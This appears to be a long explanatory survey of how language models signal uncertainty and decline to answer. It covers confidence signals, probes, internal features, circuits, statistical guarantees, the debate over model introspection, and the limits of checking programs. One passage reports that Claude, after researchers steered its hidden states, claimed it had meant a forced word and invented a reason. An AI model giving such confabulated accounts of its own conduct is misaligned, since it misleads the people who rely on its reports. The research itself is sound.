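In the Python test, the model had to write 8,000 functions taken from public code on GitHub, and each had to pass its project's own tests. A signal trained only on trivia predicted better than chance which functions the model could write, but training on other functions more than doubled its advantage over chance. The trivia-trained signal's calibration transferred worse than its discrimination. The signal was mostly too low on the other tests, and on the missing-word test it was low for nearly every question, whether or not the model could answer it.

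The signal also responded to information in the prompt. For a question about which American state's rodeo hall of fame dates from 2013, P(IK) was 18%. Adding an encyclopedia article about the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame to the prompt raised it to 78%, although the training had used only questions without added context.

A high P(IK) could mean only that a question is easy for any model. To test this, the researchers compared two models of equal size trained on different text, using trivia questions that only one of them got right. Each model's P(IK) averaged 46% to 48% on the questions that only it could answer, and 41% on those that only the other could. So P(IK) depends somewhat on the particular model, but much of it seems to reflect how hard the question is in general.

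Two of their smaller results matter for chatbots that are supposed to abstain. When "none of the above" replaced one of the options in a multiple-choice test, the largest model chose it too rarely, even after seeing examples. A model with further training on human preferences looked badly miscalibrated, but dividing its token scores by 2.5 before turning them into probabilities fixed most of the problem on three tests. Preference training had exaggerated the model's confidence, but that confidence still carried information about whether its answers were correct.

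### Disagreement among repeated answers

A model that is guessing will often guess differently the next time. Counting different strings would exaggerate the disagreement, because "Turin" and "at the University of Turin" are the same answer to the question of where Peano taught. *Semantic entropy*, which Farquhar and colleagues described in *Nature* in 2024, therefore groups the answers by meaning before measuring how spread out they are. A language model usually does the grouping. The entropy is

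H = −Σ p(m) × ln p(m)

where p(m) is the share of answers with meaning m and the sum runs over all the meanings. (A more refined version weights each answer by its probability.)

Suppose that six out of ten answers mean Turin, three mean Rome and one means Milan. Then

H = −(0.6 ln 0.6 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.1 ln 0.1) = 0.31 + 0.36 + 0.23 ≈ 0.90 nats

Entropy is measured in nats when the logarithm is natural. Ten answers with ten different meanings would give the maximum, ln 10, or about 2.30 nats. If the six Turin answers came in three different wordings, twice each, entropy computed over the exact strings would be 1.56 nats, and the model would look much less certain of Turin than it is.

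If all ten answers credit Peano with proving that arithmetic is incomplete, there is one meaning, its share is 1, and H = −1 × ln 1 = 0. Ten correct answers would also score 0. Semantic entropy measures how consistently the model answers, so a mistake that the model makes every time gets the best possible score.

The opposite failure happens when a question has many right answers. Kadavath and colleagues measured the entropy of 200 raw answers to each question, without grouping them by meaning. It predicted success on trivia, but on programming problems it became less useful as the models got larger, because larger models wrote many different programs that were all correct. (A later section deals with confidence in programs.)

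### What a stated percentage measures

*Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) supports a two-step account of abstention, in which a model produces an answer along with a confidence signal, then abstains if the signal is too low. The experiment had four phases. The model first answered multiple-choice questions with no option to abstain, so that the option could not influence the measure of its confidence. It then received the same questions with an option to abstain. In the third phase, the researchers altered the model's internal activity, and in the fourth, they told it to answer only if its confidence was above a stated threshold.

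The confidence that drives abstention may be a poor predictor of whether the answer is right. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) compared stated confidence with token probabilities rescaled to match accuracy. Across several models, stated confidence was better at predicting whether the model would later stand by its answer or abstain than whether the answer was right. The rescaled token probabilities tracked correctness.

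To test whether stated confidence also influences the decision to abstain, the researchers changed hidden states directly, a technique called *steering*. They found a direction in Gemma 4's hidden states that correlated with stated confidence, and removed the part that overlapped with the direction for token probability. Steering the model towards low confidence along the remaining direction made it abstain more often. Steering it towards high confidence had less effect, perhaps because it rarely abstained to begin with. They could not run the same test on Gemma 3 because the two directions were too similar to separate.

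*Not One Belief* (2026) describes a related finding by Miao and Ungar that the direction most predictive of accuracy was almost unrelated to the one behind the model's stated confidence. If so, a reader who sees "90% sure" learns more about how firmly the model will hold to an answer than about how likely the answer is to be right. A model may also contain information about correctness that its stated percentage does not reflect.

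### What probes add

A *probe* is a small classifier that looks for such information. Researchers collect the model's hidden states for answers they have already labelled right or wrong, then fit a weighted sum of the numbers in those states so that it comes out higher for right answers, without changing the language model.

A probe's accuracy depends on which tokens it reads. In *Language Models Know More Than They Show*, Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2025) probed the hidden states at the exact tokens that contain the answer, such as "Turin" in the middle of a sentence, and detected errors better than existing methods did. Their probes transferred only between tasks that required similar skills, which is evidence against a single internal marker of truth.

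In *Correctness Is a Direction*, Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026) built a simpler probe from fifty questions. For each question, they subtracted the average hidden state for wrong answers from the hidden state for the right one, then averaged these differences across questions. A new answer scores higher the further its hidden state lies along the resulting direction. In tests on models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, this score distinguished right answers from wrong ones with an AUC of 0.69, compared with 0.58 for token probabilities.

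The directions for science questions, school biology and common misconceptions were nearly at right angles in two of three small models. A direction fitted to the science questions helped with related school subjects but not with misconceptions. Armstrong and colleagues also used answer options written by test writers, so their direction may partly reflect how those writers phrase right and wrong options. The paper is now listed under a much less optimistic title, *Do Hidden States Know More Than the Model Says? Mostly Not*, so the researchers may have revised their conclusion.

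A probe can also score well by recognising hard questions, which a developer could do more easily from the text of the question. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) compared a probe with predictions based on the prompt alone, including the broad category of the question. Over all questions, the probe was only 2.4 percentage points more accurate than the best of these at predicting whether the model would be right. On obscure questions, it was 2.5 points less accurate. Both differences are within the noise, since accuracy varied by 3 to 6 points between parts of the data.

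*Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) found a similar result for models that pass text through the same layers several times. After accounting for question difficulty, it found that hidden states from early in the reasoning added little when comparing answers to different questions, but still helped to separate right from wrong answers to the same question. This makes them more useful for choosing between drafts than for deciding whether to answer at all.

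In *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (2026), a probe improved on a prediction from the text, but it overlooked failures that the paper classes as capability gaps more often than it overlooked near misses. If this holds generally, probes are weakest in the cases where a model most needs to abstain.

One reason may be that hidden states reflect whether a model is recalling something, rather than whether what it recalls is true. In *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2026) found that one class of hallucination produced hidden states that largely overlapped with those of factual answers, so standard detectors failed. Another class formed a separate cluster and was easy to detect. The claim about Peano's incompleteness proof could well belong to the first class, since it combines things the model has learned about logicians.

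Probes can still be useful, but these results weaken the idea that a model contains hidden information about when it is wrong. On standard tests, *Masked by Consensus*, by Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues, found no advantage in probing a model's own states instead of another model's. Whether probes find anything that an outsider could not is part of the debate about introspection, covered in the next section. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* offers an explanation. Something inside the model must produce its decision to decline, but whether an answer is right also depends on the world, and the model need not represent that anywhere.

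### Features for known and unknown names

The clearest internal evidence concerns how models come to decline to answer. Correlational studies show that some internal activity tends to occur when a model declines or lacks knowledge. Interventions give better evidence that this activity matters, because they change it and check whether the model's behaviour changes too.

In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) studied Gemma 2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters and repeated the main tests on Llama 3.1 8B. They used a *sparse autoencoder*, a second network that rewrites each hidden state as a sum of a few *features* chosen from many thousands. Individual features often respond to something recognisable, such as a subject or a style of writing.

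They asked the models for facts about basketball players, films, cities and songs. A name counted as known if the model got at least two facts right and as unknown if it got every fact wrong, and they dropped the names in between. For each feature, they calculated how much more often it was active for one group than for the other. Across all four subjects, some features in the middle layers were active almost only for known names, and others almost only for unknown ones. One feature for unknown names responded to the misspelled "Michael Joordan", and one for known names responded to the correct spelling.

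To test whether this correlation was causal, Ferrando and colleagues asked the chat version of the smaller Gemma 2 model 100 questions about unknown names. The model declined some of them without intervention, and nearly all of them when the "unknown" feature was added to its hidden states. Adding this feature could also make it decline questions about a famous player. Adding the "known" feature made it decline slightly less often, and in one example the model then invented facts about a player who does not exist. When they altered the model's weights so that it could no longer use the "unknown" direction, it declined far less often. They added random features as a control. The effects were weaker in the larger Gemma model and in Llama.

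They also found part of the mechanism. When the model answers a question about a person, certain heads (parts of the attention layers) fetch facts from the position of the name. Adding the "unknown" feature made these heads pay less attention to the name, even when the model had learned facts about the person.

The interventions were large, about twice the size of the hidden state itself, so they are better evidence of what the features can do than of what they normally do. A model can also recognise a name without knowing a particular fact about the person or thing it refers to. To predict errors, the researchers looked for a different feature in an older chat model, Gemma 2B. The best feature they found distinguished right answers from wrong ones with an AUC of 0.73, in the same range as the methods that Yona and colleagues reviewed. They did not test whether changing this feature changed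 the model's answers, so this evidence is only correlational.

### Declining by default

In 2025, Anthropic reported a similar mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a much larger commercial model, except that this model declined to answer by default. The researchers traced which features influenced which others as the model produced a reply. A group of "can't answer" features was active whenever a user asked the assistant something, and the model answered only when features for familiar people and subjects suppressed them.

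The model's "can't answer" features were weak or inactive when it was asked which sport Michael Jordan plays, and it answered "Basketball". When the question was about Michael Batkin, an unknown name, nothing suppressed those features, and the model apologised that it could not find a record of him.

This comparison again shows a correlation, and the researchers followed it with interventions. When they turned up the "known answer" features for Batkin, the model named a sport, apparently at random. When they turned the same features down for Jordan, its replies sometimes suggested uncertainty. But turning up the "unknown name" features did not make the model decline the question about Jordan, and the other effects required changes much larger than any seen in the model's normal activity.

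The mechanism also suggests how some hallucinations happen. When the researchers asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, the model named a famous paper that he did not write. The "known answer" features were weakly active, presumably because the model recognised his name, and they suppressed the "can't answer" features even though the model lacked the answer. Turning down the "known answer" features far enough made the model decline. A well-known name can therefore switch off the model's default of declining, even when the question about it is obscure. This explanation rests on a handful of prompts to a single model.

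### The commit-abstain circuit

*The Commit-Abstain Circuit* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) examines why a model might answer a question despite internal signs that it should not. The study covered ten models from the Qwen, Gemma, Llama, Ministral and Phi families, with 3 to 14 billion parameters. Half of the questions were unanswerable, either because they had no definite answer or because the accompanying text left out the necessary information.

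They began with the token scores just before the model writes anything. Some tokens typically open a reply such as "I don't know". The *commit-abstain margin* is

Δ = highest score of any other token − highest score of a token that opens an abstention

A positive margin means the model is about to answer. The sign of the margin matched what the model then did in about 98% of cases. The margin distinguished answerable from unanswerable questions with an average AUC of 0.81, but it was positive for more than a quarter of the unanswerable ones.

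This evidence is correlational. The margin is also approximately a sum of contributions from each attention head and each MLP block (the other main component of a layer), so the researchers could look for the components that matter. They gave each one an adjustable gate, trained the gates to raise the margin for answerable questions and lower it for unanswerable ones, and then applied pressure to open or close them all. The components whose gates resisted this pressure made up the circuit, typically about 5% of the total. Those that promoted answering tended to be in earlier layers, and those that promoted abstaining in later ones. The researchers think the model builds up a tendency to answer, and the correction comes late and is often too weak.

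They tested this by amplifying components up to threefold. When the components that favour abstaining were amplified, the models answered 20% of unanswerable questions instead of 30%, but declined 42% of answerable ones instead of 32%. Amplifying the others did the reverse. In effect, both interventions moved the models' threshold for answering without improving their ability to tell which questions were answerable.

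Removing the components that favour abstaining made the models answer more often, as expected. Removing the components that favour answering also made them answer more often, which is the opposite of what one would expect. Nguyen and colleagues explain that the answering components carry much of the information that separates the two kinds of question. Consistent with this, removing them lowered the AUC of the margin by 0.17 on average. A label such as "favours answering" therefore simplifies what a component does.

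Reading the circuit worked better than changing it. A small network trained on the contributions of the circuit's components correctly classified 81% of the questions as answerable or unanswerable, compared with 69% for the sign of the margin. It declined 13% of the answerable questions, compared with 32% for the margin. These figures imply that it still answered about a quarter of the unanswerable ones, so most of the gain came from fewer needless abstentions. On two datasets it had not been trained on, its accuracy averaged about 7 points higher than the margin's.

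Semantic entropy was close to chance in the same comparison, with AUCs between 0.42 and 0.60. The comparison does not fairly test how well it detects wrong answers, because a model can be perfectly consistent about a question that has no answer. The researchers did not test the circuit on wrong answers to answerable questions, and nobody has yet shown that it would help with questions such as the birth year of an obscure mathematician.

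### From a signal to a guarantee

None of these signals comes with a natural threshold. *Conformal* and related statistical methods choose one using a *calibration set* of questions for which the developer already knows whether the model's answers are right. These methods can use any signal that ranks answers, even an uncalibrated one.

Dong and Shinnou (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees*, control the error rate among the answers that the system gives. Suppose a developer will accept at most 10% errors. At some threshold, the system would answer 500 of the calibration questions and get 30 of them wrong, or 6%. That looks safe, but the low figure might be luck. A simple upper bound allows for this:

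upper bound = observed error rate + √(ln(1/γ) / 2n)

Here n is the number of answers given, and γ is the accepted chance that the bound is too low. With γ = 0.05 and a 6% error rate, 500 answers give a bound of 11.5%, which is too high for the developer to use this threshold. With 2,000 answers, the bound is 8.7% and the threshold is acceptable.

Testing many thresholds makes it more likely that one will pass by chance, so the method divides the accepted risk among them. With 20 thresholds, γ becomes 0.0025 and the bound for 2,000 answers rises to 9.9%, which barely passes. The system uses the most permissive threshold that passes. If none passes, it reports that the developer's limit is unattainable.

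The method guarantees that, for at least 95% of possible calibration sets, either it finds no threshold or the true error rate among the answers given is at most 10%. The guarantee doesn't cover how many questions the system will answer. The table shows results on trivia, using semantic entropy from ten answers as the signal and a tighter bound than the one above. The researchers split the data into calibration and test questions in 100 different ways.

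| Model | Errors without abstaining | Coverage at a 5% limit | Splits with no threshold at 5% | Coverage at a 10% limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 16.3% | 24% | 34 | 52% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 12.5% | 39% | 4 | 83% |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 8.8% | 62% | 0 | nearly 100% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11.5% | 72% | 0 | 94% |
| Vicuna 7B | 16.9% | 30% | 99 | 57% |

With the error rate limited to 5%, Llama could answer more questions than the larger Qwen model, although it made more errors when both models answered everything. Semantic entropy apparently ranked Llama's answers better than Qwen's. For Vicuna, the method found a threshold in only one of 100 splits, and the error rate in that split was 5.7%, above the limit.

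The experiments tried every signal value in the calibration set without dividing the risk among them, so the theorem does not strictly cover these experiments. They also counted an answer as right if its wording was similar enough to the reference, so the guarantee applies to errors as defined by that rule.

Xu and colleagues start from the other end and fix how often the system answers. To answer about 70% of questions, it sets the threshold so that about 70% of the calibration answers pass. Under the assumptions below, the chance that it answers a new question is then at least 70% and exceeds that by at most 1/(n + 1), where n is now the number of calibration questions. They then derive a lower bound on the chance that a given answer is right:

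P(right, given that the system answers) ≥ (share of right answers kept) × (accuracy without abstaining) / (share of questions answered + 1/(n + 1))

In the running example from the first section, the model had right answers to 60 of every 100 questions, and it kept 55 of them when it answered only 70 questions. With a calibration set of 10,000 questions in these proportions, the bound is about 78.5%, just under the selective accuracy of 79%. The derivation treats the accuracy on the calibration set as exact, so the bound is less reliable when the set is small.

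To improve the ranking, Xu and colleagues adjust the model's confidence according to how strongly its MLP blocks, which store much of its factual knowledge, change the hidden states as it produces an answer. Averaged over six datasets, 75% of the answers given were right, the best result among the methods they compared. This is a useful improvement, but a quarter of the answers were still wrong, which may be too many for some purposes even if the guarantee is valid.

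Both methods assume *exchangeability*, which roughly means that new questions come from the same source as the calibration questions and that their order doesn't matter. A threshold chosen on trivia has no guarantee for medical questions. The guarantee also no longer holds if users start asking about different topics or the developer updates the model.

Even when the assumption holds, the guarantee is an average over all the questions the system answers. Suppose it answers 900 questions about famous people with 2% errors and 100 about obscure people with 32% errors. The overall error rate is 5%, but someone who asks only about obscure people will get a wrong answer almost a third of the time. A developer can calibrate separately for each group if each has enough labelled questions.

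A statistical guarantee also can't help a signal detect errors that it misses. Suppose that 6% of the answers with a semantic entropy of zero are wrong because the model makes the same mistake every time. Even the strictest threshold accepts all the zero-entropy answers, so no threshold can keep the error rate among accepted answers below 5%, however many calibration questions the developer collects.

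## Whether a model's reports about its own knowledge are introspection

If someone asks a chatbot where Giuseppe Peano taught and it replies "I don't know," it may be reporting on its own memory, or it may be repeating what assistants usually say about obscure mathematicians. In the second case, another model could have produced the reply just as well. A report is introspection only if it draws on the model's internal state, beyond what an outsider could infer.

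The signals in the previous section don't settle whether a model's reports about its own knowledge are introspection. P(IK), the trained forecast of whether a model knows an answer, mostly reflected how hard a question was for any model, but the features for known and unknown names are specific to each model.

### Definitions, and a thermometer

In 2025 the researchers Comşa and Shanahan proposed an undemanding definition. A self-report is introspective if it accurately describes an internal state and that state helped to cause the report. In their example, a model wrote a sentence about elephants and then correctly judged whether its *temperature* was high or low. (Temperature is a setting that controls how often the software picks improbable tokens.)

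Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025), in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, reply with an example about body temperature. An experimenter measures a sleeping person's temperature and shows them the thermometer when they wake up. The person correctly reports a fever, and the fever caused the reading, but anyone in the room could have made the same report. Song, Lederman and colleagues therefore require *privileged access* for introspection. The process behind the report must be more reliable than any process an outsider could use with the same amount of computation or less.

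They repeated the elephant experiment with four GPT and Gemini models. When the prompt asked for a "crazy" sentence, the models nearly always reported a high temperature, and when it asked for a factual one, a low temperature, whatever the real setting was. Models judged their own temperature no better than other models did, and no better than chance. This is a hard test because the software applies the temperature after the model has computed its probabilities. The result shows that the undemanding definition counts too much as introspection, but it is weak evidence about whether models have access to what they know.

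Lindsey (2025), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, an Anthropic study, sets four conditions:

- the report is accurate;
- it would have been different if the internal state had been different;
- the state influences the report internally, and not through text that the model has already written;
- the model represents the fact that it is in that state, instead of merely expressing the state.

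The last condition matters because a model's report can be accurate even if the model has not detected anything about itself. Suppose a researcher pushes a model's hidden states towards the word "love" and asks what it is thinking about. The model can answer "I am thinking about love" because the push has made "love" the most probable word to complete the sentence.

Whether some ordinary refusals count as introspection depends on the definition. When Claude 3.5 Haiku declined to answer a question about Michael Batkin, a name it didn't know, its reply depended on internal features that respond to unfamiliar names. That probably meets Comşa and Shanahan's definition. But Lindsey notes that the mechanism for recognising names seems to be separate from those that retrieve facts, so a model could answer questions about its knowledge without introspecting.

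### Predicting one's own replies

In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) tested for privileged access by comparing models. They gave a model a task, such as continuing a list of animals, and recorded its reply. In a separate conversation, they described the same task and asked for a property of the reply the model would give, such as its second letter. The model had to answer without writing out any reasoning.

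They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 70B on 30,000 such questions about its own replies, and then fine-tuned GPT-4o on the same number of questions about Llama's replies. If Llama relied only on the training examples, GPT-4o, the more capable model, should have predicted Llama at least as well as Llama predicted itself. They also repeated the experiment with the two models' roles swapped. The table shows accuracy on kinds of task absent from the training.

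| Model making the prediction | Llama's replies | GPT-4o's replies |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 48.5% | 36.6% |
| GPT-4o | 31.8% | 49.4% |

Each model predicted itself better than the other model predicted it, so a difference in general ability can't explain the result. A lack of examples can't explain it either, because GPT-4o's accuracy at predicting Llama levelled off at about 35% after 10,000 examples. The older GPT-3.5 had an advantage of less than one percentage point when predicting itself.

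Before the fine-tuning, the models predicted their own replies about as well as someone who always guessed the most common reply, which suggests they hadn't already picked up the relevant facts about themselves in earlier training. Binder and colleagues also took the GPT-4o that had learned to predict itself and trained it on 1,000 of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's replies. This changed its behaviour without giving it any new questions about itself. On tasks where its replies had changed, its predictions matched the new replies 35.4% of the time and the old ones 21.7%.

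Binder and colleagues suggest that the models simulate themselves. To predict the second letter of the word it would put after "Near the summits of Mount", a model may internally compute "Fuji" and then extract the "u". This would explain why the models could not predict the main character of a story or the sentiment of a film review they would write, since they cannot work out either before producing the first token. Lindsey prefers to call this ability self-modelling and reserve "introspection" for access to current internal states.

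One of the negative results is closer to abstention, because it concerns how easily an answer changes, which has more to do with confidence than the answer's second letter does. The researchers trained models to predict whether a hint, or a challenge such as "Are you sure?", would change an answer. Llama was 74.5% accurate about its own answers and GPT-4o was 76.5% accurate about Llama's, so the advantage of self-prediction disappeared on this task.

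### Near-twins

A model may predict itself best simply because no other model is as similar to it. Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025) tested this in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* on 21 open models with 1.5 to 405 billion parameters, without giving them any special training.

They chose grammar and word prediction because a researcher can read a model's preferences in these areas directly from its probabilities. For two sentences that differ in a single feature, such as the form of a verb, the direct preference is

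direct preference = log P(sentence 1) − log P(sentence 2)

They also asked each model in words which sentence was better English, and measured how strongly it favoured each answer. Then they correlated each model's answers with every model's probabilities, including its own. Some of the models were versions of OLMo 2 that differed only in the random numbers from which their training started. If a model can introspect, its answers should match its own probabilities better than those of a nearly identical model.

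A model's answers did not correlate significantly more strongly with its own probabilities than with a twin's, and the correlation with its own was never above 0.25. The models usually chose the grammatical sentence by either method, so they understood the question. After allowing for similarity between models, the researchers found that models matched themselves slightly less well than expected. Word prediction gave the same result, even on nonsense sentences and random strings of words, which have no right answer that could make all the models agree.

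Llama and GPT-4o are much less alike than these near-twin models, so Binder and colleagues have not ruled out similarity as the explanation. Both studies could still be right, because Binder's models also failed before fine-tuning, and the training may have created an ability that ordinary models lack. Repeating the fine-tuning experiment with near-twins would help settle this.

*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) reports an advantage without any such training. The researchers replaced a model's explanation of its answer with one from another model that had given the same answer. The model's own explanations were more useful for predicting its behaviour. This was also true of the Gemma 3 models, which do not write out reasoning before they answer, so access to that reasoning cannot fully account for the advantage. But the replacement explanations always came from a different family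 of models, so the comparison did not include closely related models, which mattered in the work on grammar.

### Predicting one's own mistakes

For abstention, the behaviour to predict is whether an answer will be right. Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2025), in *Generalized Correctness Models*, fine-tuned Llama 3 70B and Qwen 2.5 72B to forecast success on exam questions from the MMLU benchmark, using only the question. Llama forecast its own success with 77.6% accuracy, and Qwen with the same training reached 78.2%. The two did about equally well whichever model's answers they were forecasting. When they could also see the answers, Qwen was better at judging both models, presumably because it knew more of the material.

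Ashuach and colleagues argue that real self-knowledge can go unnoticed because the same questions tend to be hard for every model. They tested three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, and the correctness of the models' answers to factual questions matched about 80% of the time. A probe that reads Gemma's hidden states can therefore predict fairly well whether Llama will answer correctly by detecting whether Gemma will. To remove this shortcut, the researchers trained the probes on all the questions but tested them only on questions that one model got right and the other got wrong.

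On these questions, probes on a model's own states did better in all nine combinations of three models and three factual datasets. They had no advantage on mathematics. The factual advantage was absent in the early layers and grew with depth, as one would expect if it came from retrieving memories that differ between models.

This is some of the best evidence that a model contains private information about which facts it knows, but the amount of such information is small. The advantage closed about 5% of the gap between the other model's AUC and a perfect score. In a larger comparison that added Qwen 3 32B, the reported figures imply an AUC of only about 0.53 to 0.61 for a model's own states, even at the best layer.

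Choosing questions on which the models disagree also puts the outside probe at a disadvantage, because any sign that its own model will succeed is then a sign that the other model will fail. The mathematics questions had the same bias but showed no advantage for the model's own probe, so the bias is probably not the whole explanation. But a probe is a researcher's tool, and its success does not show that the model uses the same information when it writes "I don't know".

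An outsider can sometimes predict even a model's internal states from the question. In a test by Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues, the prompt contradicts a fact the model has learned, for example by giving Rome as the capital of France. The model must then predict, in three broad bands, how strongly its hidden states favour the remembered answer, Paris. The researchers took success as a sign of introspection.

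Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, gave a simple classifier only the model's representations of two names, such as "France" and "Rome", before any layer had processed them. The classifier chose the right band 57% of the time for Gemma 3 27B, compared with 48% for the model itself. They suspect the classifier picks up how common the names are.

### Inserting a thought

Lindsey avoided this problem by changing the model's internal state directly. For each of 50 words, Lindsey recorded Claude's hidden states for the prompt "Tell me about" followed by the word, then subtracted the average for other words to get a representation of the concept. In a new prompt, Claude was then told that a researcher could inject "thoughts" into it and asked whether it detected one and what it was about. On some trials, Lindsey added the representation of a concept such as "bread" to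 its hidden states.

Claude Opus 4.1, then one of Anthropic's most capable models, reported an injection and named the concept on only about 20% of trials, even at the best layer and strength. In 100 trials without an injection, it never claimed to detect one. The question was the same in both cases, so the model could not have inferred the injection from it. When researchers did not explain the experiment and asked only whether the model was experiencing anything unusual, 2 out of 50 replies suggested introspection.

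In another experiment, Lindsey forced Claude to reply with a word unrelated to the conversation, such as "bread", and then asked whether it had meant to say that. Claude usually called the word an accident. When Lindsey added the concept of bread to Claude's hidden states from before the reply, Claude more often said it had meant the word and invented a reason for it. Claude apparently consulted those earlier states to answer, so altering them led it to give a false report.

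In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Lederman and Mahowald (2026) repeated the injection test with 821 concepts in two large open models, Qwen 3 235B and Llama 3.1 405B. Neither model reported an injection when there was none. At the best layers, Qwen detected an injection in 54% of its usable replies and Llama in 32%, but Qwen named the right concept at most 14% of the time and Llama at most 13%. Three quarters of Qwen's wrong guesses were "apple".

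When steering stopped before Qwen began its reply, Qwen still detected injections about as often but mentioned the right concept much less. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models detect that something has happened without identifying what it is. Steering makes the models tend to talk about the concept, which is why they sometimes name it.

The two studies tested several explanations that do not involve introspection:

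| Other explanation | Test | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Steering makes the model answer "yes" to anything | Lindsey asked unrelated questions that the model normally answers with "no" | no more "yes" answers than usual |
| The model works out the concept from words it has already written | Lindsey counted only replies that reported an injection before naming the concept | the 20% figure already excludes such replies |
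| Claiming an injection gives the model an excuse to mention the concept | Lindsey invited the model to name any concept it liked if it detected nothing | it still detected injections in 18% of 50 trials |
| Steering makes the model answer "yes" to questions that resemble the test | Lederman and Mahowald asked Qwen whether another model had received a thought, and whether it felt that it had hands | at many layers, as many "yes" answers about the other model as about itself; at one setting, 29% "yes" to having hands |

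The last explanation accounts for the results at many layers. At some other layers, Qwen answered "yes" to the real question more often than to any of the other questions, so part of the effect remains unexplained.

Singh and colleagues think what remains could be a general sensitivity to anything unusual. They added trials in which the prompt told the model that it was obsessed with a concept, but the hidden states were left alone. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen 3 32B, which could detect injections in the original test, often reported an injected thought in these trials too. This is not clearly a mistake if the only choices are an injection or nothing, since the prompt does push the model towards the concept. But even when the models could also name the prompt as the cause, they failed to tell the two kinds of manipulation apart. Llama performed near chance, and Qwen mostly reported no intervention.

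Singh and colleagues could not test Claude in this way because the experiment requires access to its hidden states. They conclude that passing the original test is not enough to show that a model can introspect, but they do not conclude that models cannot. They think passing their own test would not be enough either, because a program that prints "my activations were altered" whenever some internal number exceeds a threshold could be very reliable without representing anything about itself. They want evidence from inside the model that a separate process monitors the ordinary one.

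Lederman and Mahowald are more willing to call such reports introspection. They point to an influential account of human introspection in which people also detect that something has happened in their minds and then make up what it was. Much of this disagreement is about what counts as introspection, since both teams found that models are bad at identifying what researchers did to them.

### Forecasting errors without introspection

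A useful "I don't know" has to predict errors, and predicting errors does not require introspection. Xiao and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen 3 8B, on records of which questions eight models had answered correctly. On MMLU, its forecasts of whether Llama 3 70B would answer correctly beat Llama's own confidence by 0.265 in AUC. With errors limited to 5% of the answers given, the small model's forecasts allowed 30% more coverage than Llama's own token probabilities. The forecasts carried over well to models not in the records, but less well to new kinds of question.

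Conversely, a model could introspect perfectly and still be unable to predict its errors. The model that keeps crediting Peano with the incompleteness proof could truthfully report that it was about to name him and that no other name was nearly as likely, and the answer would still be false. Binder and colleagues note this difference between their task and knowing what one knows. A model can compute the second letter of its own reply, but whether the reply is true depends on facts about the world that it cannot access directly.

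The ability to detect an injected concept is even less help to a model in recognizing false beliefs it acquired in training. An injection disturbs the hidden states, so there is something unusual to notice, but the hidden states that accompany a trained-in false belief are normal for that model.

Some abstentions seem to depend on the model's own state. In *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs* (2025), Ackerman used a "Delegate Game" in which a model could hand a question over instead of answering it. Most models tended to delegate questions they had been uncertain about in an earlier run, as measured by their token probabilities or by whether they had answered correctly. This held after Ackerman controlled for superficial features of the questions, although the ability was limited and depended on the context. The result fits the evidence in the previous section that an internal confidence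 signal influences whether a model abstains.

Privileged access would be most valuable for questions that one model can answer and another cannot, because on other questions an outside forecaster can rely on how hard the question is for models in general. In the experiments by Ashuach and colleagues, about a fifth of the factual questions were of this kind, and on those a model's own hidden states predicted its success only slightly better than chance.

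Efficiency may be a better practical reason to want introspection. An outside forecaster has to process every question separately, and it may need new records when the subject changes. Using a signal that the model already computes takes almost no extra computation. Under the definition by Song, Lederman and colleagues, a model could count as introspecting even if it forecast its own errors no better than an outsider that used more resources, as long as no outsider could do as well with the same resources as the model.

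## What running a program can settle, even in a simple language

HALT's checker labelled programs by comparing them with a reference solution. Running the code seems a much better way to get labels. An *interpreter*, the software that carries out a program's instructions, shows what the program does on a given input, so no facts have to be looked up. A program that finishes always gives a result, whereas search results often leave a factual claim undecided.

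How much running a program settles depends on the claim, even in a tiny language with only assignment, loops and whole numbers of any size.

### Three claims about one loop

Suppose a model writes this program, where x is the input:

```
while x > 0:
    x = x - 2
return x
```

The model then generates three claims about the program. The first is that it returns −1 when given 3. The loop takes x from 3 to 1 and then to −1, where it stops, so one run is enough to check the claim.

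The second claim is that the program always halts. Running it cannot establish this, because there is always a larger starting value of x to try, but a short proof can. If x starts at 0 or below, the loop never begins. Otherwise each pass lowers x by 2, so the loop ends after x/2 passes, rounded up.

The third claim is that the program always returns 0 or −1. This is true when x starts as a positive number, because x must be 1 or 2 just before the last pass, and subtracting 2 leaves −1 or 0. Testing every starting value from 1 to a million would therefore not refute the claim. But if x starts at −5, the program skips the loop and returns −5. One run is enough to refute the claim, provided that someone thinks of trying a negative number.

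A run that doesn't finish is harder to interpret. If the second line added 2 instead of subtracting it, any positive x would grow forever, and an observer could not tell the program from a slow one that would eventually finish. *CWM* (2025), a report on a code model of that name, points out that nobody can observe in a finite time that a program never halts. A checker can sometimes infer it, for instance when every variable returns to an earlier value at the same point in the program, but numbers that keep growing never return to an earlier value.

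### What no checker can decide

The *halting problem* is to determine whether a given program halts on a given input. Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no general checker can do this correctly for every program and input.

If someone had written such a checker, a programmer could use it to write a contrary program. This program takes the text of another program and runs the checker to predict whether that program halts when its input is its own text. If the result is yes, the contrary program loops forever, and if the result is no, it stops. When given its own text, the contrary program therefore does the opposite of what the checker predicts, so the checker is wrong. The tiny language is rich enough for this argument because a number can encode the text of a program, and a few variables with nested loops can carry out any computation.

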